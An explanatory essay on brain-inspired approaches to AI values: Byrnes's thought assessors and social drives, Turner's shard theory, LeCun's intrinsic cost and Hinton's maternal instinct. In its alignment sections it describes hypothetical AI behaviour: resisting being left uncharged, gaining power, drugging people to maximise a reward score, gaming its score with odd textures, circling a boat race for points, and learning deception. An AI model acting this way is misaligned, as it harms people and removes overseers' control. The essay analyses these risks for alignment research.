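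Many human feelings are hard to explain by brainstem circuits alone. People can feel ashamed of a mistake they made in front of a scientist they admire, but no brainstem circuit represents "scientist". The magazine Asterisk describes Byrnes's proposed solution, a set of circuits in the learning subsystem that he calls thought assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular output of the steering subsystem, such as crying or fleeing. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, including one that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

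### From tickling to jokes

Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples:

1. An innate circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger, such as tickling, but no signs of serious trouble.
2. A thought assessor receives signals from many learned neurons and tries to predict the laughter.
3. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken.
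4. Later, more abstract mixtures of safety and danger, such as a joke or an awkward moment, activate the assessor and lead to laughter.

A simple learning rule shows how step 3 could work. Suppose a baby laughs at peekaboo while a lamp is on, but not at the lamp alone. One neuron responds to peekaboo and another to the lamp, and the prediction is the sum of the active neurons' weights. After each event, each active neuron's weight changes by half the prediction error. Both weights start at 0, and the first game of peekaboo raises both to 0.5. When the lamp is then on alone, the prediction is 0.5 but the baby doesn't laugh, so the lamp's weight falls to 0.25. After three rounds of both events, the weights are 0.72 for peekaboo and 0.14 for the lamp, and with more rounds they approach 1 and 0.

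### Neural evidence for the theory

The best evidence for the two subsystems comes from recent atlases of the cells in the mouse brain. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) points out that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons but consist largely of copies of a few cell types, while the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum have far more types. One would expect this if learning regions evolve by adding capacity and steering regions by adding specific functions. The paper also cites experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation.

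The variety of cell types does not show how many of them produce rewards. Chen and Macosko's own example of a complicated innate behaviour is swallowing, which requires coordinating dozens of muscles with breathing. A brain might need many specialised cells for reflexes like this even if it had no thought assessors.

The evidence for thought assessors is less direct. Asterisk reports that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to or further from an older bird's song, so a brain can base rewards on a learned memory. Asterisk also reports that researchers have found laughter circuits in tickled rats, which would support the innate trigger for laughter but not the learned link to jokes.

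### What a genome cannot locate

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner applied the point about reflexes to human values in general. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees, and plan to let it learn what trees are, then reward it according to its estimate of how many exist. Before training, they can't write the code to read that estimate because they don't know which of the network's internal numbers will represent trees.

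Turner argues that the same problem applies to the genome, which would have trouble connecting innate circuits to learned concepts such as death, family or cheating on a partner. An innate circuit could reward the sight of a cute face, because signals from the retina arrive in a predictable place. But people learn the concept of death during life, and the neurons that represent it probably differ from person to person. This limit is separate from Zador's genomic bottleneck, which restricts how much a genome can specify.

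Turner argues that a concept such as "person" doesn't always form in roughly the same place relative to other concepts, because the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept in them, so it can't explain why they care about other people. In 2022, Turner put the chance that the genome directly accesses several such concepts at between 3 and 8 per cent. Turner concludes that most values must develop indirectly, from much simpler reward circuits.

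One of the critics' three main objections is that evolution built circuits for hunger, fear and other bodily states long before the cortex evolved. The cortex learns to predict these states, so its concepts become linked to them without the genome having to find the concepts. For example, thinking about an armed stranger can set off the body's old fear response. Turner agrees that the argument should have said more about this, but doubts that anyone has shown how far such links give the genome access to abstract concepts. Byrnes's thought assessors are one proposal for how the links could form.

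Another objection is that the genome can use a crude substitute for a concept. For example, a chick imprints on a moving thing that is usually its mother but sometimes a person, which is the kind of mistake a substitute would cause. Critics suggest that attraction and empathy may start similarly, from faces, voices and smiles. Turner replies that these are direct sensory cues, which the argument allows, and that nobody has identified a cue that reliably picks out being cheated.

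The third objection is that values are partly heritable. Genetic differences explain some of the variation in people's political attitudes, and the influence of genes on behaviour tends to increase with age. Turner responds that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for mathematics. Genes could affect both by changing the settings of the learning process. Byrnes adds that people with different innate rewards may need years to find the ways of life that suit them, which would explain the increase with age. Values could therefore be heritable without genes specifying them directly.

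### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this argument into shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. When a baby drinks juice, the sugar triggers an innate reward, which strengthens whatever brain activity led to the drinking. Later, seeing or thinking of juice activates a "juice shard", which makes the baby more likely to choose plans that lead to juice. Other shards do the same for things such as play or friends, and decisions result from competition between shards.

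On this view, a person's values are a collection of such influences, not a single quantity to maximise. Engineers might then be able to give an AI similar values by finding suitable rewards and experiences, without writing the values down. Critics say that much of the theory repeats older models of competing subsystems, and that it needs a mathematical form before it can make precise predictions. They also worry that rewarding an AI for seeming helpful could produce a shard for deception. Turner replies that rewarding a successful lie need not strengthen a general tendency to lie, because the effect depends on which computations the reward reinforces.

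### LeCun's intrinsic cost and Hinton's maternal instincts

LeCun would give engineers more direct control. His 2022 position paper describes an AI with a hard-wired module called the intrinsic cost, which receives a description of the current or predicted state of the world and outputs a single number that measures discomfort. The AI plans its actions to keep this number low in the long run, and a separate module, the trainable critic, learns to predict future costs. LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost module fixed to prevent the AI from drifting towards bad behaviour.

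A low battery or extreme heat would raise the cost. New situations, human company, praise and signs of joy in people nearby might lower it, and a robot with legs might also lower it by standing up.

In a related proposal, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an August 2025 speech that developers should give AI a maternal instinct (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He expects any intelligent agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so he thinks people can't rely on dominating it. He said the only existing model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He thinks most AI systems with a maternal instinct would choose to keep it because they wouldn't want people to die.

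LeCun responded on LinkedIn that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own approach, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. In LeCun's version, an AI could act only to achieve the goals it was given, within hard-wired guardrails. These would include empathy, subservience to humans, and many simple rules, such as not running people over. LeCun compared the guardrails to parental instincts, which he noted also lead people and other animals to care for helpless or cute creatures of other species.

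The simple rules are the most practical part of this plan, because a program can already detect a person in a robot's path. Empathy and subservience are much harder to define. LeCun's remark about other species illustrates the problem. Whatever makes people care for babies also makes them care for kittens, so it doesn't depend on an exact concept of a human child. A built-in instinct in an AI could likewise respond to the wrong things or fail to respond to people.

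### Scoring an AI's kindness

*LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that some of the drives LeCun proposes would work against human control. An AI with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to stop people from leaving it uncharged. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons to gain power. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for learning, and even the goal of designing a better solar cell gives an AI reasons to keep running and acquire resources.

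Byrnes also doubts that the social drives would make an AI kind. LeCun's paper doesn't specify how to build them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People watch video recorded by a robot and rate each frame for contact with humans, joy, company, praise and pain. A neural network learns to predict their ratings, and engineers then freeze its weights and put it in the cost module. In the simplest version, with every rating from 0 to 10 and all weights equal, the AI would try to maximise this score:

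score = contact + joy + company + praise − pain

Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and gives them morphine and heroin until they thank it. The table uses his ratings for this case and made-up ratings for an ordinary day when the AI is helpful.

| Situation | Contact | Joy | Company | Praise | Pain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpful day | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 22 |
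| People kept drugged and grateful | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

Adjusting the formula doesn't easily help. Doubling the weight on pain lowers the ordinary day's score to 21 and leaves the drugged people's at 40. Capping every positive rating at 6 still gives the drugged people 24. Engineers could add a penalty for confinement, rated 0 on the ordinary day and 10 for the drugged people, who are strapped to beds. Subtracting it once lowers their score to 30. Subtracting it twice lowers their score to 20, so the ordinary day scores higher, but this only corrects a case that someone has already imagined.

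Byrnes objects that there is no strong reason to expect the AI to avoid plans such as drugging people. He doesn't claim that it would certainly drug them, and he points out that people can know about heroin without wanting to take it.

### Two generalisation problems

Two networks have to generalise correctly for the design to work. The first predicts people's ratings, and it must do so accurately for scenes very unlike the frames that people rated. Byrnes imagines an AI that enjoys films of happy people because they raise its score. It starts editing its own films and discovers that certain strange textures raise the score even further, although they have nothing to do with happiness.

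The second is the critic, which must estimate the scores of plans unlike any the AI has tried. Searching through more plans makes the critic's errors more serious, because the AI becomes more likely to choose a plan that the critic has overestimated. Suppose every plan would really score 22, but the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest estimate will average about 27 among ten plans and about 34 among 10,000.

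One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that the cost module would probably receive the AI's internal description of a scene rather than raw video. Byrnes accepts that this might ease the first problem, but people would then have to label descriptions they may not understand. The descriptions would also change as the AI learned, while the cost module stayed fixed. Another reader proposed updating the cost module slowly under human supervision and keeping the AI's most general concepts nearly unchanged for years so that people could keep up. This might prevent the mismatch, but it would limit what the AI could learn. LeCun's 2025 list of guardrails, as The Decoder reports it, addresses neither problem.

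### Sympathy, approval and what researchers have built

Despite these criticisms, Byrnes thinks built-in drives are worth pursuing. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function can produce something other than ruthless power-seeking. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, published the same month, he complains that researchers study how to maximise rewards but rarely which rewards to choose. For example, an engineer may intend to punish an AI for lying, but the penalty applies only when someone detects the lie, so it punishes getting caught instead.

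Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, concentrates on two drives. Sympathy reward makes a person feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when the friend seems to suffer. Approval reward works the same way when the friend's feelings are about the person who gets the reward. In Byrnes's example from *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, someone talking with Zoe finds her pleasure rewarding and so comes to want her approval. Byrnes would leave out the hostile versions of these drives, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering.

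Sympathy alone could still lead an AI to drug patients, because it rewards happiness however it comes about. Byrnes hopes that approval would counteract this by making the AI proud of being honest, helpful and respectful of people's wishes. People can be proud of their honesty even when nobody is checking, but Byrnes worries that such pride might depend on some risk of getting caught, which would disappear if the AI became far more powerful than everyone else. He also worries that the AI might extend its sympathy to teddy bears, or withhold it from people.

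Engineers also face a dilemma about when to stop training these reactions. If they keep updating them from human labels, the AI may eventually reach situations where the labels no longer reflect what people intended. If they stop, the AI's concepts will keep changing, and the reactions it learned earlier may no longer fit them. Byrnes's favourite plan is to build an AI that loves to understand things and takes pride in sharing them truthfully, but he expects even this to fail.

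Researchers have built some simple drives. Byrnes cites curiosity rewards, which helped reinforcement-learning agents succeed at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Social drives are still proposals. Byrnes's *Notes* suggests ways to add sympathy and approval to an AI but reports no experiment that does so, and it says that a detailed model of human emotions would help but does not yet exist. The closest working method rewards language models for answers that people like. This resembles approval, but the rewards stop when training ends, whereas a built-in drive would keep operating while the system learned from experience.

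### Values from human text

Marblestone argues in Transformer that an AI might not need built-in drives if it can acquire values from what people have written. A model that learns to predict human text also takes on a rough average of the values in it, he argues, and developers can then adjust the model to make it honest and helpful. He thinks this is probably easier than aligning a system that learns entirely from its own experience. In an early OpenAI experiment, for instance, agents in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Marblestone warns that an AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous".

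Byrnes largely agrees about the danger. He considers reinforcement-learning agents much harder to align than today's language models, and he expects brain-like AI to lack human social instincts unless engineers deliberately add them. He disagrees about which kind of AI will matter most, predicting that the field will return to reinforcement-learning agents, partly because people can learn to drive with so little practice. But new drivers bring earlier experience, and readers pointed out that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human abilities. Asterisk notes that Byrnes's theory won't contribute much to AI safety if language models reach general intelligence without becoming more brain-like.

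It is also unclear how much of human morality comes from innate reward. Some researchers think people's values are mostly cultural concepts, learned largely through language and only loosely connected to their drives. If so, learning values from text is fairly similar to how people learn them. Byrnes's counterexample is high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. This shows that understanding other people's values isn't enough to share them. However, training a language model teaches it what people value and also rewards it for writing as they would.

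Human text contains plenty of bad behaviour too, including the science fiction that Kutasov and colleagues suspected of influencing Claude. A model can therefore learn many possible characters from text, and later training affects which one it adopts. According to Transformer, this training increasingly consists of rewarding correct answers. If such rewards came to shape most of a model's behaviour, values learned from text would offer less protection. In July 2026, Byrnes argued that this had not yet happened and that language models still got most of their abilities from imitation.
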